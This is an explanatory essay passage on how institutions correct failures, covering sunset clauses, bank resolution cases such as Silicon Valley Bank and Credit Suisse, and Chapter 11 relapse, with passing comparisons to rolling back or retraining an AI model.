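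Letting the cuts expire would have raised taxes for most households and returned the top rate from 37 to 39.6 percent. Republicans again controlled both chambers and the presidency, and they made most of the cuts permanent in a law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. In 2017, Senate Republicans had used the expiry to make the cuts look cheaper. To make the extension look cheaper too, they measured its cost against a forecast that assumed the cuts would continue anyway, so it appeared to cost almost nothing.

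Households had grown used to the cuts, and letting them expire was much harder than letting the weapons ban end, because most voters would have seen a loss. A sunset clause is therefore a weak check on a law that regularly benefits a large majority, even if the benefits are expensive.

### Expiry compared with rollback

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o because the company had found a fault. A legislature chooses a sunset date before the law has had any effect, and unless legislators renew it, the law ends on that date whether it has worked well, worked badly or not been tested. The closest equivalent in software would be a model that shut down on a fixed day, with no replacement ready, unless several managers agreed to keep it.

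A sunset clause has one advantage over rollback because it takes effect even if everyone in charge is distracted or deadlocked, while rollback needs somebody to notice the problem and be willing to act. A sunset clause can therefore end a power that no majority would ever vote to repeal. But the weapons ban and Idaho's regulations also expired this way, when the people who wanted to keep them failed to agree in time.

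An expiry also removes legal authority without undoing what people did under it. The end of Section 702 did not delete the messages already in the databases, and the end of the Texas Lottery Commission did not close the lottery. A legislature can write a sunset clause so that an older rule returns, as the 2017 tax law did with the old tax rates, but this restores only the wording of the rule. Had the old rates returned at the end of 2025, they would have applied to households that had spent eight years buying homes and planning their retirement under the lower rates.

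## Resolution of failing banks

Resolution is the process in which a public authority takes control of a failing bank and sells it, recapitalizes it or winds it down. It is the fastest tool that governments use to correct institutions. A legislature sets a sunset date years ahead, but a bank can fail within two days, and the authority often resolves it over a single weekend.

### Why banks have their own procedure

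An ordinary firm that can't pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court, which stops creditors from collecting while the firm negotiates with them. A bank's creditors include its depositors, so the same pause would prevent companies from paying wages and households from paying rent. Other banks waiting for payments from the failed one could run short of money too.

Banks can also suffer runs. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 10 in cash and 95 in loans. It is solvent, but the loans will take years to be repaid, and selling them quickly would bring in only 70. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank can pay out only 80, so the people at the back of the queue get nothing. A depositor who hears a rumour has good reason to withdraw even without believing it, because other depositors may withdraw first.

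Deposit insurance removes that reason for most people. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Banks pay regular charges into the insurance fund, which held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025 (Gentry, 2025, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*). The FDIC can also borrow another $100 billion from the Treasury.

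Delay can be expensive because the fund pays when a bank's assets fall short. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes how regulators in the 1980s often let troubled banks stay open, which in many cases increased the eventual losses. In 1991 Congress told regulators to act earlier and to choose the cheapest way to close a bank. Once a bank's tangible equity (roughly, what its owners would have left after it paid its debts) falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership.

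### The steps of a US receivership

In a typical failure, the FDIC knows weeks in advance that a bank is in trouble. Its staff value the loans and quietly invite other banks to bid. On a Friday evening the state or federal regulator that licensed the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The shareholders lose control at once. FDIC staff work through the weekend, and on Monday the branches open under the buyer's name. Over the following years, the receiver sells whatever the buyer didn't want and pays the creditors in an order set by law, with depositors ahead of bondholders and shareholders last.

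The FDIC has to pick the option that costs the insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank owes depositors 100, of which 70 is insured, and the receiver could sell its assets piece by piece for 80. The FDIC would pay the insured depositors 70 and take over their claims on the bank. Insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, so each recovers 80 percent. The FDIC would get back 56 and lose 14, and the uninsured depositors would lose 6 of their 30.

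Suppose another bank offers to take all the assets and all the deposits if the FDIC pays it 12. The FDIC would otherwise lose 14, so it accepts, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. If the best offer requires the FDIC to pay 17, it has to refuse, even though accepting would protect every depositor.

Congress allowed this test to be waived only under the systemic-risk exception. The Treasury Secretary can waive the test, after consulting the President, if applying it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must first recommend the waiver in writing. Other banks must then repay any loss through a special charge.

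When no buyer is ready, the FDIC can create a bridge bank, a temporary bank with a new licence and a chief executive the FDIC chooses. It takes over the deposits and most of the assets and keeps serving customers while the FDIC looks for a buyer. The law allows it to operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

Bank failures are rare. According to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency opened only two receiverships that year, in a country with more than 4,300 banks. Most banks that fail are also small. American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending* mentions a Chicago bank with $261 million in assets that closed in January 2026, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $19.7 million. Completing a receivership takes much longer than the weekend, and the FDIC was still managing 44 at the end of 2025.

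### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and around nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank had put much of the money from its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

| March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
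| Wednesday 8 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise capital |
| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10 | With requests for another $100 billion waiting, California's regulator closes the bank and appoints the FDIC |
| Sunday 12 | The Treasury invokes the systemic-risk exception for this bank and for Signature Bank, which New York closes that day |
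| Monday 13 | A bridge bank opens with all the deposits |
| Sunday 26 | First Citizens, a bank based in North Carolina, agrees to buy the bridge bank's deposits and loans |
| Monday 27 | The branches open as part of First Citizens |

The bank was sold 16 days after it closed, and depositors were without their money for one weekend. On the Friday, the FDIC had promised access by Monday only to insured depositors. Uninsured depositors would get a partial payment within a week and a claim on whatever the receiver recovered. An auction over the weekend produced no acceptable bid. Thousands of companies did not know whether they could pay their staff, and officials feared that uninsured depositors would start runs on other banks.

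### What the guarantee cost

In March 2023 the FDIC expected Silicon Valley Bank to cost the insurance fund $20 billion and Signature $2.5 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gruenberg* (2023). A year later the FDIC put the total at $22.5 billion, including $19.2 billion for protecting uninsured depositors. The estimate for uninsured depositors at the two banks has since fallen to $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service in July 2026.

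The two banks had $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so the guarantee saved those depositors an average loss of about 7 percent. The true figure is somewhat higher, because many depositors had withdrawn their money before the banks closed. Most companies could have survived a loss of that size, but having to wait for their money was a more urgent danger.

The FDIC is recovering the $16.7 billion from 110 large banks and had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025. It will set the final amount after it sells the remaining assets and the lawsuits end. In August 2026, more than three years after Silicon Valley Bank closed, a judge rejected its former parent company's $1.71 billion claim against the FDIC (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

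Nobody can observe what depositors would have done without the guarantee, so it is hard to say whether it was necessary. The Congressional Research Service thinks it may have prevented a wider run, but also that other banks might have coped without it. The guarantee did not save First Republic, another Californian bank with many uninsured deposits, which failed on 1 May. It also gives large depositors less reason to check whether a bank is sound, though shareholders and bondholders still have a reason to check because they were not protected.

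Officials had stretched the exception before. They invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009. None of these uses was for a bank in receivership, and two were to justify programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to banks in receivership. Only two of the six uses have cost the FDIC money, partly because three of the planned interventions never took effect.

### How a bail-in works

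Selling a failed bank requires a buyer, and few banks are large enough to buy one of the biggest. A bail-in instead recapitalizes the bank with money its own investors have already put in. Regulators require large banks to issue debt that an authority can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes 80 to depositors, 12 to holders of bail-in debt and 2 to holders of subordinated contingent debt, which ranks lower. The remaining 6 is shareholders' equity. The bank then loses 10 on bad loans.

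| | Before the loss | After the write-off | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in debt | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Contingent debt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equity | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Equity and contingent debt absorb the first 8 of the loss, holders of bail-in debt lose the other 2, and depositors keep all their money. The bank can now cover its debts exactly, but it has no equity, so the next bad loan would make it insolvent. The authority therefore turns another 5 of bail-in debt into shares. This leaves equity of 5 on assets of 90, or 5.6 percent, close to the 6 percent the bank started with. The holders of bail-in debt, who were owed 12, now have bonds worth 5 and own the whole bank.

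A bail-in can bring equity back to 5 only if the loss is 15 or less, and at 15 the authority would have to convert all the remaining bail-in debt. A larger loss would leave the bank short of capital, and a loss above 20 would reach the deposits or the insurance fund. A bail-in also brings in no cash. Depositors may keep withdrawing even after the bank is solvent again, so the central bank usually has to be ready to lend to it.

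### Banco Popular, June 2017

Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, was losing deposits quickly when the European Central Bank declared on the evening of Tuesday 6 June 2017 that it was failing or likely to fail. Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles large failing banks in the euro area, cancelled the shares and the lowest-ranking bonds. It converted the next layer of bonds into new shares and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. The branches opened as usual on Wednesday. Depositors and senior bondholders lost nothing, and Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to cover the bad property loans.

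The Board had to decide on very rough figures. Its valuer, the accounting firm Deloitte, put Popular's value between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion. EU law entitles investors to compensation afterwards if they lost more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte also made that later comparison and concluded that they would have recovered nothing in an insolvency, so in 2020 the Board refused compensation. Investors objected that Deloitte was judging a case it had already worked on. The EU's courts rejected the main challenges to the resolution in 2022 and, on appeal, in 2024.

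### The Credit Suisse write-down, March 2023

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had prepared a bail-in for Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, but the government chose a merger with the other, UBS. AWP's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. The next day, the government issued an emergency ordinance on lending to the bank. On Sunday 19 March, it announced the takeover. By the end of the month, Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion Swiss francs in emergency loans, all of which the state and central bank later got back.

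The same Sunday, the government amended its ordinance and FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, worth about 16.5 billion francs at face value. AT1 bonds are contingent debt, like the 2 in the example, and investors expect them to take losses only after the shareholders. But the shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, while the bondholders got nothing.

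About 3,000 of the bondholders appealed. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after certain events, and the court found that none had happened, because Credit Suisse had enough capital at the time and the state's support gave it cash without directly affecting its capital. Taking the bondholders' property therefore needed a clear basis in law. The court held that the existing banking act was too vague and that the clause added to the ordinance that Sunday was unconstitutional. It also rejected FINMA's argument that the order was a political act of state security, beyond the reach of any court (DLA Piper, 2025).

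FINMA and UBS both appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling until it decides. The bonds therefore remain worthless for now (Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). UBS's appeal was still pending in October 2026 (Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*). In the United States, an appeals court in New York held in July 2026 that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune from the bondholders' suit (SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*). Some investors are also pursuing arbitration under investment treaties.

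### What a court can undo

Even if the Federal Supreme Court upholds the ruling, it cannot restore Credit Suisse as it was on 18 March 2023. UBS absorbed the bank in 2024, and the old shareholders have UBS shares or have sold them. The Federal Administrative Court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off. A reversal could make UBS liable for the bonds. Proud (2025), in *How Credit Suisse's cocos could rise from the dead*, called this outcome perverse, because FINMA and the government made the decision. UBS had also agreed to the takeover on the understanding that these debts were gone, so reinstating them would change one part of the deal and leave the rest in place.

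Other legal systems tend to resolve such disputes with money. Under EU law, a court that annuls a resolution decision generally leaves later transactions in place where this is needed to protect buyers who acted in good faith, and the injured investors receive compensation. In the United States, a court generally can't stop the FDIC from using its powers as receiver, though creditors can sue for payment. These rules let an authority sell a bank overnight to a buyer who doesn't have to fear giving it back. However, investors face a long wait and may never be compensated.

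The Swiss cases also show why legal powers need to exist before a crisis. After the rescue, the finance ministry cancelled or cut the unpaid bonuses of Credit Suisse's three highest levels of management. It relied on an article of the banking act written years earlier for banks that are too big to fail. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the cuts, as it had against the write-off, but the Federal Supreme Court overturned the bonus decision in September 2026. Proud had pointed out that the higher court usually agrees with the lower one, and this reversal means the bondholders can't be sure of keeping their victory. But FINMA will have to defend the write-off with an ordinance amended on the day of the rescue and with passages of the banking act that are much vaguer than the article on bonuses.

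### Temporary nationalization in Sweden and Britain

A government can also keep a failing bank going by becoming its owner. Sweden did this after a property crash in the early 1990s. The state already owned most of Nordbanken, one of the country's largest banks, and in 1992 it bought out the private shareholders. It also took over Gota Bank, whose parent company had gone bankrupt, and guaranteed the debts of every Swedish bank. It moved the two banks' worst loans into separate companies, whose staff could sell the property that secured them without also having to run a bank. The larger of these companies, Securum, finished its work in 1997, although officials had expected it to need 10 to 15 years.

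Sweden merged the two banks and began selling shares in 1995, three years after the takeover. It sold the last of its shares in Nordea, the bank's successor, in 2013. The support cost about 65 billion kronor, or 4 percent of a year's national income. Estimates of the net cost range from almost nothing to 2 percent, depending largely on the value assigned to the shares that the state kept.

The United Kingdom's rescue of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) took longer to unwind and ended in a loss. The government put in £45.5 billion in 2008 and 2009 and came to own about 84 percent of the bank. RBS then lost money every year until 2017, and ministers were reluctant to sell shares for far less than the state had paid. They sold the first shares in 2015 and the last on 30 May 2025, by which time the bank had renamed itself NatWest. Sales, dividends and fees brought in about £35 billion, so taxpayers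 lost roughly £10 billion, not counting interest on the government's borrowing.

That figure leaves out what the collapse of RBS would have cost, which was probably much more. The rescue preserved accounts and payments for millions of customers, but the bank closed or sold most of its international business. Its assets fell from more than £2 trillion in 2008 to about £700 billion when government ownership ended.

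### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. It put them in conservatorship, in which an authority runs a company to preserve it, whereas a receiver for a failed bank closes the old company. Officials intended this to be temporary, but it was still in place 18 years later. Delouya (2026), in *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*, quotes the economist Susan Wachter, who doubts that anyone in 2008 expected it to last that long.

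The companies are no longer close to collapse, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, could in principle release them from its control. But they now back about 70 percent of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Investors accept a low return on those loans because they expect government support. If the government withdrew that support, investors would want a higher return, and mortgages would cost more. Successive administrations and Congresses have disagreed about what to do and put off the decision.

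The conservatorship also made money for the government. The Treasury put about $190 billion into the two companies, and in 2012 it changed the terms to take nearly all their profits. By 2019 it had received more than $300 billion. Shareholders sued over the change, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million in their favour. The Treasury also has a claim of roughly $388 billion on the companies, which officials would have to convert, reduce or cancel before private investors could take over.

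The most recent attempt to end the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has stalled. In August 2025 the Trump administration met large banks to plan a sale of up to $30 billion in shares (Coen, 2026, *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren't*). Bill Pulte, the housing official in charge of the plan, then also became acting director of national intelligence. In October 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028 (Asianet Newsable, *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*). By mid-November the effort had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

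The FDIC stopped running Silicon Valley Bank after 17 days, because the old bank was closed and the new owner had taken the customers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac survived as companies in conservatorship, which has no expiry date, so somebody has to decide that they are ready to leave and accept the blame if mortgage rates then rise.

### What makes resolution fast

A bridge bank opened three days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, not much longer than the one day OpenAI took to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. The FDIC could move that quickly mostly because of work done years before. It already had the legal power to act without the consent of managers or shareholders, a fund to pay depositors, and staff who had closed hundreds of banks. Regulators also require the largest US banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how an authority could take them apart quickly.

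These preparations cost money in years when no large bank fails, which makes them easy to cut. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to scale back the planning requirements significantly and reduce banks' insurance charges by $4 billion a year, about a third (Hill (2026), in *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*). Some of the plans may be longer than they need to be, and a government may not follow its plan, as happened with Credit Suisse. But an authority can't write a plan or build up a fund over the weekend when it needs them.

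Noticing the fault took much longer than remedying it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, some more than a year old. They had identified weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates but did not force the bank to fix them in time. The correction took well over a year from those first warnings.

Resolution also restores less than a rollback, which brings back an earlier model that worked. The FDIC could not return Silicon Valley Bank to a sound earlier state, because the losses on its bonds were real and somebody had to bear them. It kept the accounts and payments running and, for a time, kept most of the staff, but it replaced the owners and top managers.

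A closed bank cannot repeat the behaviour that ruined it, but other banks still can. The government has protected large depositors at two banks that few had considered too big to fail, so large depositors may now be less careful about where they put their money. Congress has kept the exception that allowed this, but a recent law requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision whenever officials use the exception. The law also gives the government's auditors a wider remit to review what happened.

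## Chapter 11 reorganization and relapse

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a firm keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The process is much slower than bank resolution and can last for months. The U.S. Courts counted 10,320 Chapter 11 filings in the year to June 2026, up from 8,408 the year before.

Many companies that complete the procedure go bankrupt again. Bankruptcy lawyers call a second filing a "Chapter 22" and a third a "Chapter 33".

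### From filing to plan

Suppose a furniture chain is worth 60 as a working business, but its stock and buildings would fetch only 40 if sold separately. It owes a bank 30, secured by the buildings, and owes another 50 in unsecured debt to suppliers, landlords and bondholders.

A company seeking Chapter 11 reorganization files a petition with a federal bankruptcy court. Bloomberg Law explains that an automatic stay takes effect immediately and stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. Without the stay, each creditor would have a reason to seize property before the others did, and together they would destroy some of the company's value.

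The managers normally stay in charge. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* describes the company as a debtor "in possession", with the powers and duties of a trustee. The judge can bring in an outside trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement, but this is rare. The company can borrow new money with the court's approval, and the judge can rank the new lender ahead of older ones, since few people would otherwise lend to a bankrupt firm. It can also drop leases and other contracts that neither side has finished performing. If it drops the lease on a shop, the landlord can claim damages, but only as an unsecured creditor.

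For the first 120 days, which the judge can extend to 18 months, only the company may propose a plan. The plan sorts creditors into classes and sets out what each class will receive. In this example, the company owes the bank 30 on a new loan, the unsecured creditors get all the shares in the reorganized company, and the old shareholders get nothing. The shares are worth 30, so the unsecured creditors recover 60 percent.

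### How the classes vote

A class of creditors accepts the plan if those voting for it hold at least two thirds of the amount voted and make up more than half of those voting. Suppose ten unsecured creditors vote, one with a claim of 20 and the other nine with claims totalling 30. If the largest creditor votes against the plan, the class rejects it even if the other nine vote for it, because they hold only 60 percent of the amount. Requiring a majority of the creditors voting protects small creditors. Without it, a creditor with a claim of 40 out of 50 could accept the plan for the whole class alone.

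If a class accepts the plan, its decision binds its dissenting members, provided that each gets at least what a liquidation would have paid them. Here a liquidation would pay the bank its 30 and leave 10 for the unsecured creditors, which is 20 percent of what the company owes them.

The judge can also confirm a plan over the objection of a whole class, which lawyers call a cramdown. At least one class that loses something under the plan must have accepted it, not counting the votes of company insiders. The plan must not discriminate unfairly against the objecting class. If unsecured creditors object, nobody ranking below them may keep anything on account of their old claims or shares unless the plan pays those creditors in full.

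The furniture chain's shareholders get nothing, so the law counts them as rejecting the plan, but the judge can confirm it anyway. Their best hope is to argue that the business is worth more than the plan assumes. If it were worth 90, 60 would be left after the bank's claim. The unsecured creditors could take only 50 of that, and the shareholders would be due the other 10.

### The feasibility test

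A judge must also find that the plan is not likely to lead to liquidation or another financial reorganization, unless the plan proposes one. This test, in section 1129(a)(11) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, is meant to prevent relapse.

*Revisiting the Recidivism* (Altman, 2014) reports that judges usually approve a reorganization plan unless an opponent brings convincing evidence against it. Judges do sometimes refuse, as in *In re Wiggins Farms, Inc* (Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, 2012). The farm business in that case expected $90,000 a month from a partnership that leased its equipment, but there was no written contract, earlier payments had been only 60 percent of that amount, and some of the partners were also bankrupt.

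Most forecasts are harder to disprove, and they tend to be too optimistic. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a sample in which 85 percent of companies had less shareholders' equity in their third year after bankruptcy than their plans projected.

Altman, a finance professor, suggests that courts use a statistical score as an independent check:

Z″ = 3.25 + 6.56X₁ + 3.26X₂ + 6.72X₃ + 1.05X₄

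X₁ is current assets minus current liabilities, X₂ is retained earnings, and X₃ is profit before interest and taxes, each divided by total assets. X₄ is the book value of equity divided by total liabilities. Healthy companies score high, and companies in default typically score near zero. Altman calculated scores for 60 reorganizations that ended in another bankruptcy filing and 81 that, by his count, did not. Just after bankruptcy, the first group averaged 2.39 and the second 4.84.

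A judge would still make many mistakes with this score. A cut-off of 3.5 would have flagged 35 of the 60 reorganizations that failed and 11 of the 81 others. But Altman estimates that only about 18 percent of independent reorganized companies refile. Among 1,000 such companies, the score would flag about 106 of the 182 that would refile and 111 of the 818 that would not. A judge who rejected every flagged plan would therefore block about one successful reorganization for each failure prevented. The data are also rough, since two companies, Loehmann's and Heartland Wireless, appear in both groups with different scores for what seems to be the same reorganization.

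### What changes and what carries over

Chapter 11 can rewrite a company's debts, replace its owners and end its leases and some of its contracts. Its products, most of its staff, its working routines and its competitors usually remain. In Bloomberg Law's *Repeat Chapter 11 Filers Dominate 2023 Bankruptcy Landscape*, restructuring adviser John Yozzo says companies in Chapter 11 often have too little time, money or staff to fix operating problems. In his view, the procedure saves jobs but rarely makes an uncompetitive company competitive.

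Unresolved operating problems explain much of the relapse after Chapter 11. Altman cites a 1993 study in which 32 percent of large reorganized companies filed again within four years, and most of those companies blamed operating problems. The American Bankruptcy Institute gives Geneva Steel in Utah as an example. The company was far from its customers, sold mostly basic products at low margins and had an inefficient system for reheating steel. It filed in February 1999, when cheap imports pushed prices down, and left bankruptcy in January 2001 with a government loan guarantee. It still had most of the same weaknesses, including its location, and filed again about a year later.

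Some plans also leave the company with too much debt. Altman cites research on 172 companies that had cut their debts substantially in Chapter 11 but still owed more, relative to their size, than was typical in their industries. Creditors may prefer to keep a right to fixed payments, and managers may promise more than the business can earn.

Keeping the old managers may hurt a company's performance after bankruptcy. In *Postbankruptcy Performance and Management Turnover*, Hotchkiss (1995) studied 197 public companies that had emerged from Chapter 11, mostly in the 1980s. More than 40 percent continued to make operating losses in the next three years, and companies whose earlier managers had stayed involved in the restructuring tended to do worse. This association doesn't show that keeping the managers caused the worse results, because good managers may be unwilling to join the weakest companies.

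Chapter 11 mainly changes what a company owes and to whom. Any change in how the company operates depends on what managers do with the time and money this gives them, whereas retraining an AI model changes its behaviour directly.

### How often companies relapse

Estimates of the relapse rate range from 4 to 42 percent, depending on which companies a study covers and how it defines relapse. Some of the most disputed figures come from the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who compared bankruptcy courts in two studies, one written with Sara Kalin and the other with Joseph Doherty.

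| Study | Companies | What counts as relapse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotchkiss | 197 public companies, mostly from the 1980s | Another bankruptcy or a private debt restructuring | 32% |
| Altman | 1,775 reorganizations and acquisitions in Chapter 11, 1981–2010 | Another filing, 1984–2013 | 15% |
| LoPucki and Kalin | Large public companies that emerged in 1991–96 | Another filing by February 2000 | Delaware 30%, New York 23%, elsewhere 5% |
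| LoPucki and Doherty | 98 companies still public after plans confirmed in 1991–96 | Another filing within five years | Delaware 42%, New York 19%, elsewhere 4% |

Hotchkiss's rate is about twice Altman's partly because she included private deals with creditors. The rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. Altman's 272 repeat filings were about 7.5 percent of all Chapter 11 filings by public companies in his data and 15 percent of the cases that ended in a reorganization or an acquisition. The rate rises to 18 percent when he counts only companies that stayed independent. The 7.5 percent figure is the least useful because it includes companies that closed and so can't file again.

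Studies that follow companies for longer also find more relapses. Altman found that 22 percent of repeat filings came within two years of the company's emergence from bankruptcy and 44 percent came more than five years after it. Ames, a chain of department stores, emerged in December 1992 and filed again in August 2001, so a five-year study would count it as a success. But the longer a company survives, the more likely it is that a second failure has a new cause. LoPucki chose five years as a reasonable limit for blaming a second failure on the first reorganization.

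No one can calculate a full relapse rate for 2024–2026 yet, because a company that left bankruptcy in 2024 has had only about two years to fail again, and most repeat filings come later. JD Supra's *2025 Bankruptcy Roundup* lists the well-known chains Forever 21, Claire's and Joann among the repeat filers of 2025. Joann, which sold fabric and craft supplies, had left its first bankruptcy only in April 2024.

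### The dispute over Delaware

LoPucki argued that competition between courts caused Delaware's high refiling rate. Large bankruptcies bring a judge prestige, and a company's managers and lawyers often have some choice about where to file. In his view, judges attracted these cases by being too lenient, and the practice then spread to other courts.

*Beyond Recidivism* (Baird and Rasmussen, 2006) accepts that Delaware's refiling rate was unusually high but argues that there were too few cases to show why. About half of Delaware's large cases were prepackaged, meaning the company had negotiated a plan and collected its creditors' votes before filing. Half of the companies with prepackaged plans filed again. But courts elsewhere handled few such cases afterwards, so lax treatment of prepackaged plans can't have spread to them.

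Without the prepackaged and other prenegotiated cases, only nine companies remain in the Delaware group, and three of them refiled within five years. Baird and Rasmussen point out that counting only refilings within four years cuts the number by two thirds, from three companies to one. When LoPucki and Doherty counted companies that went out of business, the rates were 24 percent in Delaware, 25 percent in New York and 13 percent elsewhere, a much smaller gap than for refilings. Altman also cites later research that found similar failure rates in Delaware and other courts.

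Whether fast plans are too lenient matters more now than in the 1990s. According to Waldock's research, companies had arranged a plan or a sale in advance in more than 55 percent of the Chapter 11 cases filed after the 2007–09 recession.

### Comparing reorganization with liquidation

A relapse rate doesn't measure the effect of Chapter 11, because companies that reorganize differ from those that liquidate. Creditors are more likely to support a plan if the business looks worth saving. In S&P data reported by Longoria and Sabater (2025), 56.3 percent of the 688 companies that filed in 2024 sought to reorganize. Those companies would probably have had better prospects than the rest under any procedure.

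A low relapse rate can also be a sign that a court is too cautious about which companies it reorganizes. Suppose two courts each receive 100 similar companies. The first reorganizes 80, of which 16 fail again, and the second reorganizes 50, of which 5 fail again. The second court has half the relapse rate (10 percent against 20 percent), but it produces 45 lasting reorganizations, compared with 64 at the first.

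Courts often assign cases to judges at random, which gives researchers a fairer comparison. Some judges are more willing than others to convert a Chapter 11 case into a liquidation, so similar companies face different risks of liquidation by chance. Suppose strict judges liquidate 50 percent of companies and lenient judges 30 percent. Five years later, 66 percent of the buildings in the strict judges' cases are in use, against 70 percent in the lenient judges' cases. For every 100 companies, the 20 extra liquidations leave 4 more buildings empty. Dividing 4 by 20 shows that liquidation lowers the chance that a building is in use by 20 percentage points for companies whose outcome depended on the judge.

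Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson used this method in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (2019) and found that the buildings of liquidated companies were used less in the long run than those of reorganized companies, mainly in places with few potential users or poor access to finance. Reorganization therefore preserves something of value in those places. The result applies to borderline companies, since every judge would liquidate a hopeless one. Continued use of a building also doesn't show that the original business survived.

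In a working paper, *Judge Specific Differences in Chapter 11 and Firm Outcomes* (2013), Chang and Schoar found that companies whose judges tended to rule for debtors were more likely to file again or shut down, and their sales grew more slowly. Unlike LoPucki's figures, this comparison can separate the judge's influence from the kinds of companies that chose each court, and it suggests that lenient rulings cause some relapses.

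### General Motors, 2009

A company can also sell its business early in the case, before creditors vote on any plan. General Motors filed on 1 June 2009, after months of emergency loans from the US government. The government had set up and financed a new company, which bought most of General Motors' factories, brands and contracts. The judge approved the sale on 5 July, and it closed on 10 July, 39 days after the filing.

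The US Treasury received about 61 percent of the new company, the Canadian and Ontario governments 12 percent, and a health fund for retired union members 17.5 percent. The old company got 10 percent and rights to buy more shares, both to be distributed to its creditors. It kept the unwanted factories, polluted sites and many of the lawsuits, and spent years winding them up.

A sale of this kind needs the judge's approval but not a vote by class or a feasibility finding. Some bondholders objected that the government had in effect settled who would be paid and had favoured the union's fund over them. The judge replied that the only realistic alternative was liquidation, because nobody else had offered to buy or finance the company.

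The new General Motors made a profit in 2010 and has not filed for bankruptcy again. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it invested. Besides restructuring its debts, General Motors dropped or sold four of its eight American brands, closed factories and cut its network of dealers. The government had also forced out the chief executive before the filing.

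Some of the company's old habits continued after the sale. In 2014 it recalled 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some employees had known of problems with the switch years before the bankruptcy, and an internal inquiry described meetings where everyone agreed on a plan and then nobody followed it up. In 2016 an appeals court allowed many owners and crash victims to sue the new company, because the old one had not given them proper notice of the sale.

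### Spirit Airlines, 2024–2026

Spirit Airlines, a pioneer of very cheap fares in the United States, first filed for Chapter 11 in November 2024, ten months after a federal judge blocked its merger with JetBlue. Its reorganization plan turned about $795 million of debt into shares and brought in $350 million of new investment. Spirit turned down an offer from its rival Frontier and left bankruptcy on 12 March 2025.

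Spirit Airlines' reorganization plan had strong support and moved quickly. Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* gives the view of Cleary lawyers that Spirit treated the case as "business as usual" and left many of Chapter 11's most powerful tools for changing operations unused. The airline had forecast a net profit of $252 million for 2025 but lost almost $257 million between 13 March and the end of June.

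On 29 August 2025, less than six months after leaving bankruptcy, Spirit filed again. This time it cut routes and gave back many of its leased planes. According to AviationPros' *Spirit Airlines Seeks to Start Orderly Wind-Down to Sell Assets*, it reached a deal with creditors to shed billions of dollars in debt and lease obligations, and planned to leave bankruptcy by the summer of 2026.

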